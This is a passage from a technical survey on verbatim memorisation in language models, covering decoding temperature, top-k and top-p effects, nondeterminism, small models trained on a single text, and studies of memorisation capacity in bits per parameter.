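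At T = 1.5, each probability is raised to the power 2/3 and then rescaled. The correct token's 0.99 becomes 0.993 before rescaling. If a single rival holds the remaining 0.01, that becomes 0.046, and the correct token's share is 0.993 / 1.040, or 0.955. If the 0.01 is split evenly among 50,000 rivals, each goes from 0.0000002 to 0.000034. Together they add up to 1.71, so the correct token's share is 0.993 / 2.703, or 0.37.

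| Temperature | Correct token, one rival | 100-token copy | Correct token, 50,000 rivals | 100-token copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9986 | 87% | 0.99999 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 37% | 0.99 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.955 | 1% | 0.37 | 3 × 10⁻⁴² % |

The two models have the same loss on the text, and at temperature 1 they copy it equally often. At 1.5, one still copies it about once in 100 samples, while the other almost never copies more than the first few tokens correctly. A real model falls between these two cases, usually with a few plausible alternatives to the correct token and a long tail of very unlikely ones. S is enough to calculate the chance of an exact copy at temperature 1, but other temperatures require the whole distribution at each position.

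Label smoothing spreads the leftover probability evenly, which is very close to the second case. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the ideal smoothed model's probability for each correct token from 0.9 to about 0.9996, so it produces an exact 100-token copy 96% of the time instead of once in 38,000 samples. The weights are the same at both temperatures, so repeated failures at temperature 1 are weak evidence that a model hasn't learned its text.

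Lowering the temperature helps only where the correct token ranks first. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and its one rival has 0.6, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the correct token's probability to 0.36, and it approaches 0 as T does. If a text has one correct token that ranks second, as the Pythia 12B passage does, lowering the temperature makes that token less likely and the other correct tokens more likely, so an exact copy is most likely at some intermediate temperature.

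### Top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p sampling both discard some rivals and divide the correct token's probability by the total that remains. In the case with 50,000 equal rivals, top-k with k = 40 keeps the correct token and 39 rivals with a combined probability of 0.0000078, so the correct token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999992. Plain sampling would copy a 10,000-token text exactly twice in 10⁴⁴ tries, while top-k would do so 92% of the time. If a single rival has the whole 0.01, top-k with k = 40 makes no difference, because it keeps that rival.

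Top-p sampling has a stronger effect, because it picks the same token as greedy decoding wherever the correct token's probability alone reaches the threshold. With p = 0.9, a text whose correct tokens all have a probability of at least 0.9 is reproduced exactly every time, whatever its length, so every entry in the first table would become 1.

Both methods can also make an exact copy impossible. If the correct token has a probability of 0.05 and a wrong one has 0.95, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the wrong one, so it can never produce the text. Plain sampling would choose the correct token about once in 20 tries.

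These rules explain a result that surprised Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024). In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, they expected top-p sampling to reduce copying by occasionally choosing a token outside the memorised text. They fine-tuned two small models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, for one epoch on about 500,000 web texts, of which 8,120 appeared between 2 and 30 times. They then prompted the models with the first 150 tokens of the repeated texts. The table gives the share of texts that the models reproduced.

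| Model and copies in training | Greedy | Top-p, p = 0.2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 copies | 69% | 69% | 37% |
| 125 million, 30 copies | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| 350 million, 20 copies | 75% | 75% | 59% |
| 350 million, 30 copies | 99% | 98% | 95% |

At 30 copies, top-p with p = 0.8 barely reduced copying. The models gave most of the memorised tokens a probability above the threshold, so sampling could pick only those tokens. At 20 copies, many tokens were still below the threshold, and p = 0.8 cut the smaller model's copying by nearly half. The "ineffectiveness" in the paper's title therefore applies mainly to texts that a model has learned thoroughly. A model trained on one text for hundreds of epochs should usually have learned it that thoroughly, provided training has driven the loss low.

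### Where the copy begins and ends

The formula e^(−S) includes the first token only if the training text began with a start marker. Without one, the model was never trained to predict the first token, so the user has to supply it.

The calculation leaves out the prompt, because the model does not have to generate it. The half-trained ferry model has a 0.004% chance of reproducing the text from the start marker. Given "the ferry left the island", it only has to produce "at" and "noon", and the chance is 0.25 × 0.636, or 16%. If a text has one difficult token, the most effective prompt extends just past it.

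The calculation also requires the prompt to match the training prefix exactly, including any hidden marker that software adds. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses a 25-token prompt from *The Great Gatsby*, and one of those tokens is the start marker. If a model is trained with the marker but generates without it, it gets prefixes that were not in its training, so its training loss no longer determines the chance of a copy.

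If the training text finished with an end marker, the model learned to stop there, and the marker's probability is one more factor in the product. Without an end marker, the model continues past the last word because it was never trained to stop. What comes next is hard to predict, since no gradient step trained the model on a prefix that long. But if the training program laid copies of the text end to end, the model learned that the first word follows the last, and it will probably start again.

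An output that contains the whole text and then continues is an exact copy under some definitions and not others. Borec and colleagues let their models write until an end marker or 512 tokens. Hayes and colleagues avoided the question by comparing a fixed 50 tokens. In an experiment on a single short text, the simplest rule is to generate as many tokens as the text contains, compare them with the text, and report separately whether the model would have stopped there by itself.

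### Near-exact copies

One wrong token makes a copy inexact, but the formula doesn't measure how much the rest of the output will differ from the text. With a probability of 0.99 for each correct token, sampling copies the 1,000-token text exactly about once in 23,000 tries. If the model always returned to the text after a mistake, samples would have ten wrong tokens on average and otherwise match the text. If it never returned, they would follow the text for about 99 tokens on average before diverging.

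After writing the wrong year in the handball entry, Pythia 12B recovered and carried on with the rest of the entry, and its output differed from the training text in only 10% of the tokens. Borec and colleagues saw the same tendency in outputs that were not exact copies. They measured overlap with the true text using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on shared runs of up to four words. The smaller model's inexact outputs scored between 0.71 and 0.84 for texts with 30 copies in training, and 0.02 or less for texts it had seen once.

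The chance of a near-exact copy is much harder to calculate. One pass through the model gives the probability of one text, but with a vocabulary of 32,000, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token text in at most two tokens. Hayes and colleagues suggest drawing samples and counting the close ones. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculate that estimating a chance of one in 1,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 samples.

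Their lower-compute method uses beam search, keeping 20 partial texts at each step. It collects the most probable continuations, keeps those within a set number of edits of the true text, and adds up their probabilities. An edit is one token inserted, deleted or replaced. The total can miss some variants, so the true probability is at least as high.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. The greedy output, a close variant, was slightly more likely, at 14.8%. The chance of an output within five edits of the passage, including an exact copy, was at least 71.6%. Most sampled outputs that failed an exact-match test would therefore still be versions that a reader would recognise at once.

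Some of these differences are trivial. In one passage, Llama 2 70B failed to produce an exact copy only because it put a space after a dash where the target text had none. For 1,606 passages from the novel, the model passed a probability threshold of one in 1,000 only when near-exact copies counted. Of those, 1,289 had no chance of an exact copy under top-k sampling with k = 40. The gap was narrower for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, where 1.42% passed the same threshold with exact copies and at least 2.57% did when up to five edits were allowed.

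### Why greedy decoding can still vary

According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), greedy decoding repeats its output only if the weights, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment all stay fixed. On a commercial server, the numerical environment usually changes from one request to the next.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

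Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The company found that this order varies with the batch size, which is the number of users' requests the server processes together and depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the chip splits up and orders the additions. A common explanation had been that the processors in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but the company found that the calculations in a model's forward pass are repeatable if the server handles exactly the same set of requests.

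When the researchers rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed generation, and in a separate test on a smaller model, their better version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a deterministic mode based on this work to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

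Numerical precision also affects whether the copy is exact. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, compared outputs across hardware, software and precision settings and found that evaluations often neglect the effect of precision. As a remedy, they propose storing the weights in 16 bits but doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits.

Rounding can change a greedy choice only if it eliminates or reverses the gap between the two highest scores. If the correct token has probability 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01, the gap is 4.6, far larger than the usual rounding differences. If the two have 0.501 and 0.499, the gap is 0.004, and rounding differences on a busier server could reverse their order. A thoroughly learned text should therefore come out the same on any server, while a text with one near-tie may be copied exactly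 on some runs and not on others.

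## Experiments: networks trained from scratch on one example or a few texts

In theory, a network must reproduce its training text if its summed loss is low enough and generation starts where the text starts. This doesn't establish how low the loss gets in real training runs, or how a network behaves when it starts from an input it never trained on. The cleanest experiments on unfamiliar inputs used pictures.

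### One picture

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to output whatever image they were given, using a single 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7 as the training data. A network can reach zero training loss on this image either by copying every input or by ignoring the input and always drawing the 7. To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers tested it on other digits, pictures of clothes and computer-generated patterns.

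| Network | Output for an unfamiliar image |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | mostly noise |
| Fully connected, six layers | close to the training image |
| Convolutional, up to five layers | close to the unfamiliar image itself |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | outlines, as if from an edge detector |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | the training image |

Each unit in a fully connected network receives the whole image, while each unit in a convolutional network receives a small patch, and the same weights apply to every patch.

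In the one-layer fully connected case, the network multiplies the image by a matrix of weights, and each gradient step changes that matrix only along the direction of the training image. The part of a new image that lies along that direction produces the 7. The rest is still multiplied by the random initial weights, so it produces noise.

Stacking linear layers doesn't increase the range of functions a network can represent. The deeper linear networks nevertheless output the 7 for almost any input, so the difference must come from the path that gradient descent takes through the weights. The 20-layer convolutional network was also capable of more than it learned from one example, since it learned to copy its input when trained on 60,000 images.

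An autoencoder is a network trained to return its own input. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a deep convolutional autoencoder on a single photograph for 2,000 steps. When they fed it white squares, random noise and new photographs, it returned the training photograph each time. They also proved that a linear convolutional network needs at least s − 1 layers to do this for an image s pixels wide. With fewer layers, some output pixels have no connection to some input pixels.

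A language model trained on one text may likewise receive a prompt from outside that text. It might recite the text anyway, produce gibberish or echo the prompt, and which it does may depend on the network's design. The image results don't establish what a transformer would do, because those networks produced a whole picture in one pass and were trained on the squared error of the pixels, whereas a language model generates one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues left language to future work.

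### A film that starts from noise

One image experiment comes closer to free-running generation. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a network on 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie* to output the next frame when given one, with the last frame leading back to the first. When they started it from random noise and fed each output back in as the next input, its outputs converged to the training frames and went through all of them in order.

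This works because each pass shrinks small errors. In a smaller experiment with two sequences of ten handwritten digits, one trip round the sequence shrank a slight disturbance to roughly 0.3% of its size. Radhakrishnan and colleagues stress that fitting the data doesn't guarantee this shrinking. A network can map every frame to the next one perfectly and still push nearby images further away, so that starting from noise wouldn't recover the film.

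Text has no equivalent of a slightly wrong frame, because a wrong token is simply a different token.

### One short story

The best-documented trial on a single text is a textbook exercise. In *Pretraining on Unlabeled Data*, Raschka trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from random weights on Edith Wharton's short story "The Verdict", which has 5,145 tokens. Raschka used the first nine-tenths of the story for training and the rest to measure the loss on unseen text. Training took ten epochs, or 90 gradient steps. After each epoch, the model used greedy decoding to continue "Every effort moves you", a phrase from the book's examples that is unrelated to the story.

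| Epoch | Training loss | Loss on unseen part | Greedy output after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.11 | 8.34 | a string of commas |
| 5 | 3.73 | 6.16 | scraps of the story in broken grammar |
| 7 | 1.88 | 6.23 | longer scraps, spliced together |
| 9 | 0.54 | 6.39 | 19 words copied exactly, a slip, then the story again |
| 10 | 0.39 | 6.45 | 33 words copied exactly, up to the length limit |

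By the end, the unfamiliar prompt had much the same effect as the noise in the film experiment. The model wrote one linking word, "know", then recited the story from the middle of a sentence.

The slip at epoch 9 happened after a character "threw back". The story continues with "his head", but the model wrote "the window-curtains", which belong to another scene. A few words later it reached "donkey", which also occurs at that point in the story, and continued correctly with the next sentence. A spring 2025 course at San Diego State University reran the program and got a final training loss of 0.358. Its model began at the same passage and correctly wrote "his head".

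Raschka's final training loss of 0.391 is far too high for sampling to copy the text reliably. At that loss, sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 300 million tries, and the whole training portion about once in 10⁷⁸² tries. A summed loss below ln 2 would guarantee a copy by greedy decoding, but that requires a mean loss of about 0.00015, some 2,600 times lower. The loss was still falling steeply when training stopped, however, having been 0.985 only 15 steps earlier.

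Raschka then sampled from the same model at temperature 1.4, choosing among the 25 most probable tokens. The output was a jumble with hardly a phrase in common with the story. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 22* (2025), a blog post on the same exercise, shows a similar jumble. Its author thinks memorisation happens in training and is unavoidable when a model this size keeps training on 20,000 characters. Temperature and top-k, which the book's chapter treats as remedies for memorisation, change only whether the model repeats what it has stored.

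In the same trial, the model began to overfit before it could copy the text. According to Manning, the book's publisher, it overfits after epoch 2, when the loss on unseen text stops improving much. That loss still fell until epoch 7, when it reached its minimum of 6.13, and then rose. Stopping there would have left a model with a training loss of 2.1 that could not yet copy a sentence.

Even with more training, the model might not have copied the full story. Raschka's program cut the text into 18 fixed windows of 256 tokens, and the model can read at most 256 tokens at once. If the model started from the first word and copied perfectly, after 256 new tokens it would have to drop the first token to make room. Every other token would then shift one position earlier, into an arrangement that never occurred in training, so even a training loss near zero would not guarantee correct copying past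 that point. A text that fits within the model's context avoids this problem.

#### Fifteen symbols

In a much smaller trial, Andrej Karpathy trained a GPT with 12,656 parameters on the text 111101111011110, in a notebook that ArthurChiao (2023) translated as *GPT 是如何工作的* ("How GPT works"). Its vocabulary is 0 and 1, and it reads three tokens at a time. In this text, 111 is followed sometimes by 1 and sometimes by 0, so the model cannot always tell which comes next. After 50 steps its loss was 0.47.

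In this text, 111 comes before a 1 three times and before a 0 three times, so the loss over the 12 predictions can't go below 6 ln 2 / 12, or 0.35. Even at that minimum, a model starting from 111 would write the rest of the text correctly in only one sample out of 64. The trained model gave 0 a probability of 55% after 111, so greedy decoding would end every run of 1s at three, but the text has runs of four. One more token of context would have made every next symbol certain.

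Exercises like these are common. For example, a tutorial on the site Machine Learning Mastery trains a small character-level model on the four verses of "Sing a Song of Sixpence". But there seems to be no well-documented trial in which someone trains a small GPT on one paragraph or poem, has it generate from the first word, and reports both the summed loss and a comparison of the whole output with the text.

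### The one-batch check

Developers often test a network by training it on a few examples, but they rarely publish the results. In *A recipe for training neural networks*, Karpathy (2019) advises training a new network on a single batch of a few examples, as few as two, until the loss reaches the lowest achievable value. He also plots the correct answers next to the network's predictions and checks that they match exactly, because a mismatch means the program has a bug.

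For a language model, a perfect match in this plot also means that greedy decoding from the same opening will reproduce the text.

Engineers who run the check on text-generating models sometimes report, however, that the generated text is imperfect even when the training loss is almost zero. A common explanation is exposure bias. Another is that training without dropout produces a brittle solution that fails once the model's own output becomes its input, and the suggested fix is to leave dropout on at about 0.1.

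If the summed loss of a text really is below ln 2, neither diagnosis can explain why greedy decoding fails to copy it, because the model then never receives one of its own wrong tokens as input. There are several other possible explanations.

Averaging is the most likely explanation. Suppose the check uses 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each and the mean loss per token is 0.0005, which looks like zero on a graph. The total loss is then 100. Each token that greedy decoding gets wrong adds at least ln 2 to that total, so up to 144 tokens could be wrong, each in a different example.

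The generating program may also give the model a different prefix from the one in training, because of a missing start marker, a changed prompt template or padding that shifts the positions. It may cut the output short or miss the end marker. It may sample, and then an example with a summed loss of 0.1 will fail about one time in ten. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* mentions a worse bug, in which an off-by-one error gives the model the token it is supposed to predict. The training loss then goes to zero even though the model hasn't learned the text.

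Dropout could still help for other reasons. It keeps the gradients from shrinking so early, which gives the optimiser longer to fix tokens that are nearly or slightly wrong. It also trains the model on disturbed internal signals, which might make it better at returning to the text after a sampling error. In some reports, the training loss ends lower with dropout than without it. That would be surprising if the run without dropout had really fitted its examples, so the simplest explanation is that it still got a few tokens wrong. This can be checked by computing each example's summed loss separately, with dropout off, using the code that generates the text.

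### Overfitter 1.0

BananaMind's *Overfitter 1.0*, released in August 2026, is an extreme version of the check. Its developer deliberately trained a transformer with 49.89 million parameters on the reference solutions to four programming benchmarks, partly to mock AI companies' claims about benchmark scores, and the model's documentation states that it has no capabilities.

The developer split long solutions into 256-token chunks. Each chunk has its own 256-token prefix, which gives the benchmark, the task, the chunk number and a signature of the problem. The model generates each chunk separately from its prefix.

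| Unit | Share reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 99.97% |
| Chunks of 256 tokens | 99.94% |
| Whole records | 99.30% (1,423 of 1,433) |

If the wrong tokens fell at random, about 93% of 256-token chunks (0.9997²⁵⁶) would contain none. The actual figure is 99.94%, so the errors must cluster in very few chunks. Dividing 0.03% of tokens by 0.06% of chunks suggests that about half the tokens in a failed chunk are wrong, although rounding in the published figures allows anything from roughly 40% to 65%. We would expect about half if the model went wrong at a random point in the chunk and did not return to the correct text. Pythia 12B, by contrast, did return to the correct text in the handball player's entry.

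Because the errors are clustered, token accuracy is a poor measure of verbatim copying. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, accuracy would still be 99.97%, but more than a hundred times as many chunks would contain an error.

All ten failed records come from one benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. If each contains a single bad chunk, the total is about 16,700 chunks, or up to 4.3 million tokens. The vocabulary has 8,192 entries, so a token takes at most 13 bits and the whole set at most 56 million bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 180 million bits for a model this size. By that estimate, the model had more than enough capacity for the whole set, even without using the regularities in program code.

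Cutting the solutions into chunks also makes the task easier, because each chunk starts from a correct prefix, so a mistake in one can't affect the next. The 99.30% therefore doesn't measure whether the model could write a solution of several thousand tokens in one go. The prefix has to match the training format exactly, and the documentation states that ordinary chat prompts are unsupported.

### How low is low enough?

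Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Design and Analysis of few Million Parameter Transformer-based Language Models*, estimated how low training loss must fall for a model to copy its training text. They trained an eight-layer transformer from random weights on 52,671 entries from the Simple English Wikipedia, which is far more than one text but little for a language model. They saved the model when its training loss fell below 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, after 58, 94 and 169 epochs. They then gave each saved version the openings of three training entries and compared its greedy output with the rest of each entry.

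| Training loss | "Blue Moon" (one sentence to recall) | Claude Kahn (one sentence) | Wael Ghonim (about 75 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | exact | exact | wrong from the start |
| 0.2 | exact | exact | first two sentences exact, then invented |
| 0.1 | exact | exact | exact |

They suggest from this that a loss of 0.1 may be the threshold for reliable reproduction. Three entries are a very small sample, and only the third distinguishes the versions, so a different third entry could have given a higher or lower threshold.

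The result applies only to greedy decoding. At a mean loss of 0.1, sampling at temperature 1 would almost never reproduce even a 100-token passage exactly. The mean also covers the whole training set, so some entries must have had a much higher loss than others.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows the effect of length more clearly. The researchers trained the same design for 10, 50 and 100 epochs on a slightly different selection of entries and tested it on four. After 10 epochs, with a loss of 1.29, the model finished an entry on a French village correctly. For an entry on a city in the Philippines, it produced the right sentence but gave the population as 104,490 instead of 147,547. Simple English Wikipedia has many entries in that form, so the model probably learned the sentence from the general pattern and only had to memorise the number. After 50 epochs it got the number right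 too. On the fourth entry, a long biography of the diplomat Gladwyn Jebb, it made a mistake within a few words even after 100 epochs, at a loss of about 0.23.

Most of the outputs also continued past the last word of the entry into invented text. The version with a loss of 0.1 finished the sentence on "Blue Moon" and then added that the song had received a diamond certification.

The models' recall depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. When the researchers used ChatGPT to reword the three openings with minimal changes, none of the models reproduced the rest of any entry. The training text on the pianist Claude Kahn contains a grammatical error, "died in 17 November 2023", which all three models copied when given the original opening. Given the reworded opening, they wrote "died on" with the right date, which was in the prompt, but no longer recited the entry.

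Hsiao and Dutta then trained the 0.1 version further on 100 entries, with two rewordings of each opening. Given the 100 openings in a wording it had not trained on, it now produced the right continuation for 42. ChatGPT marked the continuations by meaning, so the number of exact copies may be lower.

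## Experiments: what happens as the amount of training text grows

Adding a second training text changes the answer. With one text, the start marker has only one possible continuation, so the summed loss can approach zero. With two equally common texts, a model does best by giving each a probability of one half, for a summed loss of ln 2. With N different, equally common texts, the average summed loss can't go below ln N, and a model sampling from the start marker has, averaged across the texts, at most a 1 in N chance of writing a given one. These limits don't apply when the prompt is long enough to identify a single text.

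A model trained on more text can also lower its training loss by learning the spelling, grammar and facts that the texts share, instead of storing each text separately. The loss alone therefore doesn't show how much the model has memorised.

### Leaving a text out

The older way to separate the two is to train again without the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as

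mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

They measure performance as the share of tokens that a model ranks first given the true prefix. A score of 1 would mean that models get every token right if they trained on the text and every token wrong if they didn't.

Retraining a model for every text would take far too much computation, so the researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from the rest. The researchers did this for news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia.

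Unusual text scored highest. A report printed in capital letters scored 0.65. Two nearly identical articles about stock options scored 0.04, because a model that hadn't trained on one had usually trained on similar articles. Some of the hardest texts, such as badly formatted ones, also scored low, because even models that had trained on them couldn't predict them. A low score can therefore mean either that models could predict a text without training on it or that no model learned it.

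When a network is trained from scratch on one text, the comparison model that hasn't seen the text is an untrained network. Once the trained network ranks every token of the text first, its score is almost exactly 1, whatever the text is. The measure then adds nothing to the one-pass check of whether greedy decoding reproduces the text.

### Counting bits

Morris and colleagues instead measure memorisation by compression. Arithmetic coding uses a language model's probabilities to compress a text into a string of bits. A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is its summed loss S divided by ln 2. The half-trained ferry model, with an S of 10.13, would compress its sentence to 14.6 bits. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to copy the text when S is below ln 2, which means the text takes less than one bit.

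The calculation also needs a reference model, which represents general knowledge of that kind of data:

memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the trained model

If the result is negative, it counts as zero. One example in the paper is a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model could produce that answer by doing the arithmetic. If the reference model can do it too, the answer takes few bits to encode with either model, and the formula counts little of it as memorised.

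Suppose a large model of English has a summed loss of 28 on the ferry sentence, or about 40 bits. A small model that has learned the sentence thoroughly has almost no loss on it, so it has memorised about 40 bits. Guessing each token uniformly from 50,000 would take 109 bits, but knowledge of English alone accounts for the other 69.

Researchers have to choose a reference for real text, but for random strings the reference is fixed. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, picking each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a token therefore takes 11 bits, and encoding a string takes 704. One string doesn't help predict another, so if a trained model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information it stored about that string.

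A model can store nearly all of a text and still rarely reproduce it exactly when sampled. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of new weights attached to a frozen model, on the same kind of random strings. One adapter stored 98% of the bits in 800 strings. The missing 2% is about 14 bits per string, so if the adapter had learned all the strings equally well, sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce a given string about once in 16,000 tries.

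### How many bits fit in a model

To find the capacity, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from random weights on larger and larger sets of random strings, for a million steps each. The number of stored bits rose with the size of the set and then levelled off. Networks with about 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters stored between 2.9 and 4.2 bits per parameter. The average was 3.5 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.8 in 32-bit arithmetic, so most of the extra bits of precision were not storing training data.

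The paper also includes models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the researchers used the largest to test a different prediction, about how well an outsider could tell whether a text was in the training data. Applying 3.6 bits per parameter to models of that size is therefore an extrapolation.

The measured number of bits per parameter depends on training time. Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the number was still rising slightly.

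The type of data matters too. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of invented facts, each linking a subject and a relation to a random object. They found that the required width grows only as the logarithm of the number of facts. They think earlier studies found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters because those studies trained their models too briefly and tuned too few settings.

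This figure is much higher than 3.6 bits per parameter because it leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In these experiments each new subject was a new token, and at the largest size the table held 99% of all parameters. With every parameter counted, the models stored between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per parameter at the six largest sizes.

The lowest estimate comes from Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, who trained small transformers to learn random one-token answers to four-token questions.

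| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random token strings | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Random one-token answers | 0.785 |

The estimates differ by a factor of five, but even by the lowest one, a 1,000-token text would fill at most 2% of the capacity of a model with a million parameters.

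#### Unused capacity does not guarantee a perfect fit

Changalidis and Härmä (2025), in *Capacity Matters*, trained small transformers on real statements from SNOMED, a database of medical terms. Each statement consisted of just a concept, a relation and a related concept. After 500 epochs on 50,000 statements, a one-layer model had learned 46,811. A model of the same design learned 86,776 when trained on 100,000, so the first model had not run out of capacity. The researchers could not explain why the first model missed the other 3,189 statements.

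One possible cause is the noise from training on small random batches. Basareh and colleagues found that an unlucky batch could cause a spike in the loss that took many more batches to undo, and that the problem disappeared when every step used all the facts. Changalidis and Härmä first used batches of 64, and their one-layer models learned more in a later experiment with larger batches and longer training. With a single short text, each step can use the whole text, so this noise should not be a problem.

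### Real text beyond capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real language, using 64-token pieces of web pages from the FineWeb collection. They removed duplicates carefully, because repeated pieces would have inflated the amount of copying. When the training set was very small, the models could use greedy decoding to complete every training piece exactly from its first 32 tokens.

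As the training set grew, the total amount the models memorised rose until it roughly reached their capacity, then fell. The loss on unseen text rose as the amount of data approached that capacity, then dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the loss falls, rises to a peak and falls again. In these experiments the second fall began at around 100,000 pieces, depending on the size of the model.

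This differs from the overfitting in Raschka's run on "The Verdict" because each point on the curve is a separate model trained on a different amount of text.

Morris and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how much a model can store. A model with enough room can lower its training loss by storing each piece of text separately. Once it runs out of room, it has to store what the pieces have in common, which also helps with text it has never seen.

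Models trained on the largest sets still completed some training pieces exactly. But they also exactly completed almost the same share of 10,000 unseen pieces, so the remaining matches came from predictable text. A model trained on only moderately more text than it had capacity to memorize still memorized some unusual pieces. For example, a 20-million-parameter model trained on 65,536 pieces, nearly all in English, could reproduce an entire Japanese passage given only the passage's first token.

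### Where one short text falls

"The Verdict" has 5,145 tokens, which take at most about 80,000 bits to store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 124-million-parameter model that Raschka trained on it could store about 450 million bits. Filling the model would take over 5,000 times as much text, so limited capacity doesn't push it to learn general patterns instead of memorizing the story.

It is also hard to say what those general patterns would be. Testing generalisation requires unseen text from the same source, but a single text could come from many sources. The ferry sentence could be an example of English, of news about ferries or of seven-word sentences. The number of memorised bits depends on which source we assume. It is 40 with a reference model of English and 109 with a uniform guess. A model trained on ferry news might encode the sentence in only 15 bits, and then only 15 would count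 as memorised.

Raschka tested on the last tenth of the story, which treats the story itself as the source. Testing on other stories by Edith Wharton would have been equally reasonable and could have given a different loss. The problem is smaller with thousands of texts, because a researcher can see what they have in common and hold some back at random. The choice of test was also ambiguous for the networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on one handwritten digit.

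### How long memorising takes

Several experiments show that a model with more than enough capacity to memorise its training data can generalise first and memorise later, and that the delay before it memorises grows with the amount of data. Limited capacity is therefore not the only reason models generalise.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, used artificial strings of 36 bits, divided into equal groups that each had to contain an even number of 1s. They trained GPT-style models, which write one bit at a time, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into a whole string in steps. They recorded when at least 90% of a model's strings obeyed the rule, and when more than 10% were exact copies of training strings. With groups of three, 16.8 million strings obey the rule, so a model that had learned only the rule from 4,096 training strings would copy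 one of them about once in 4,096 samples.

The number of steps before copying began was close to proportional to the number of training strings, N:

GPT: steps ≈ 2.1 × N^0.97

diffusion: steps ≈ 35 × N^1.14

Doubling the training set multiplied the time to memorize it by about 1.96 for GPT models and 2.2 for diffusion models. For 4,096 strings, the formulas give about 6,700 steps for GPT models and 460,000 for diffusion models. The time to learn the rule depended much less on the size of the training set, so models trained on more strings had a longer period in which they wrote new, valid strings.

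With small training sets, the period when a model has learned the rule but not yet started copying could vanish. When the groups had six bits, the diffusion models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 strings began copying before they had learned the rule, while those trained on 4,096 or more learned it. A single text is the extreme case, so we should expect the model to memorise it before learning any general rule.

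The formulas can't predict how long one text would take. For N = 1, the GPT formula gives two steps, but Raschka's model still had a loss of 0.39 after 90 steps. Wang and colleagues fitted the formulas to much larger sets, where the time needed to move the weights away from their random starting values makes little difference.

The GPT models also show the effect of having many texts that start the same way. In a run with 4,096 strings and groups of six, the loss was lower on training strings than on unseen strings only from about the 11th bit onwards. By that point, only a few training strings match the prefix, so a model that has memorised them can predict most of what follows.

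#### When the model is nearly full

Song and Ye measured how many epochs a model needs to get 99% of its random answers right. The result depended almost entirely on f, the number of bits to memorise divided by the model's capacity:

epochs ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 f)

| Share of capacity used, f | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15 |
| 10% | 37 |
| 25% | 190 |
| 50% | 3,100 |

An exponential is consistent with the nearly proportional growth that Wang and colleagues found. When f is small, the number of epochs barely changes, and an epoch on twice as much data takes twice as many steps if the batch size stays the same, so the number of steps grows nearly in proportion to the data. A standard transformer with the dimensions of Wang and colleagues' GPT models has about 11 million parameters. Their 4,096 strings contain about 98,000 bits with groups of three, which is roughly 1% of that transformer's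 capacity even on Song and Ye's low estimate.

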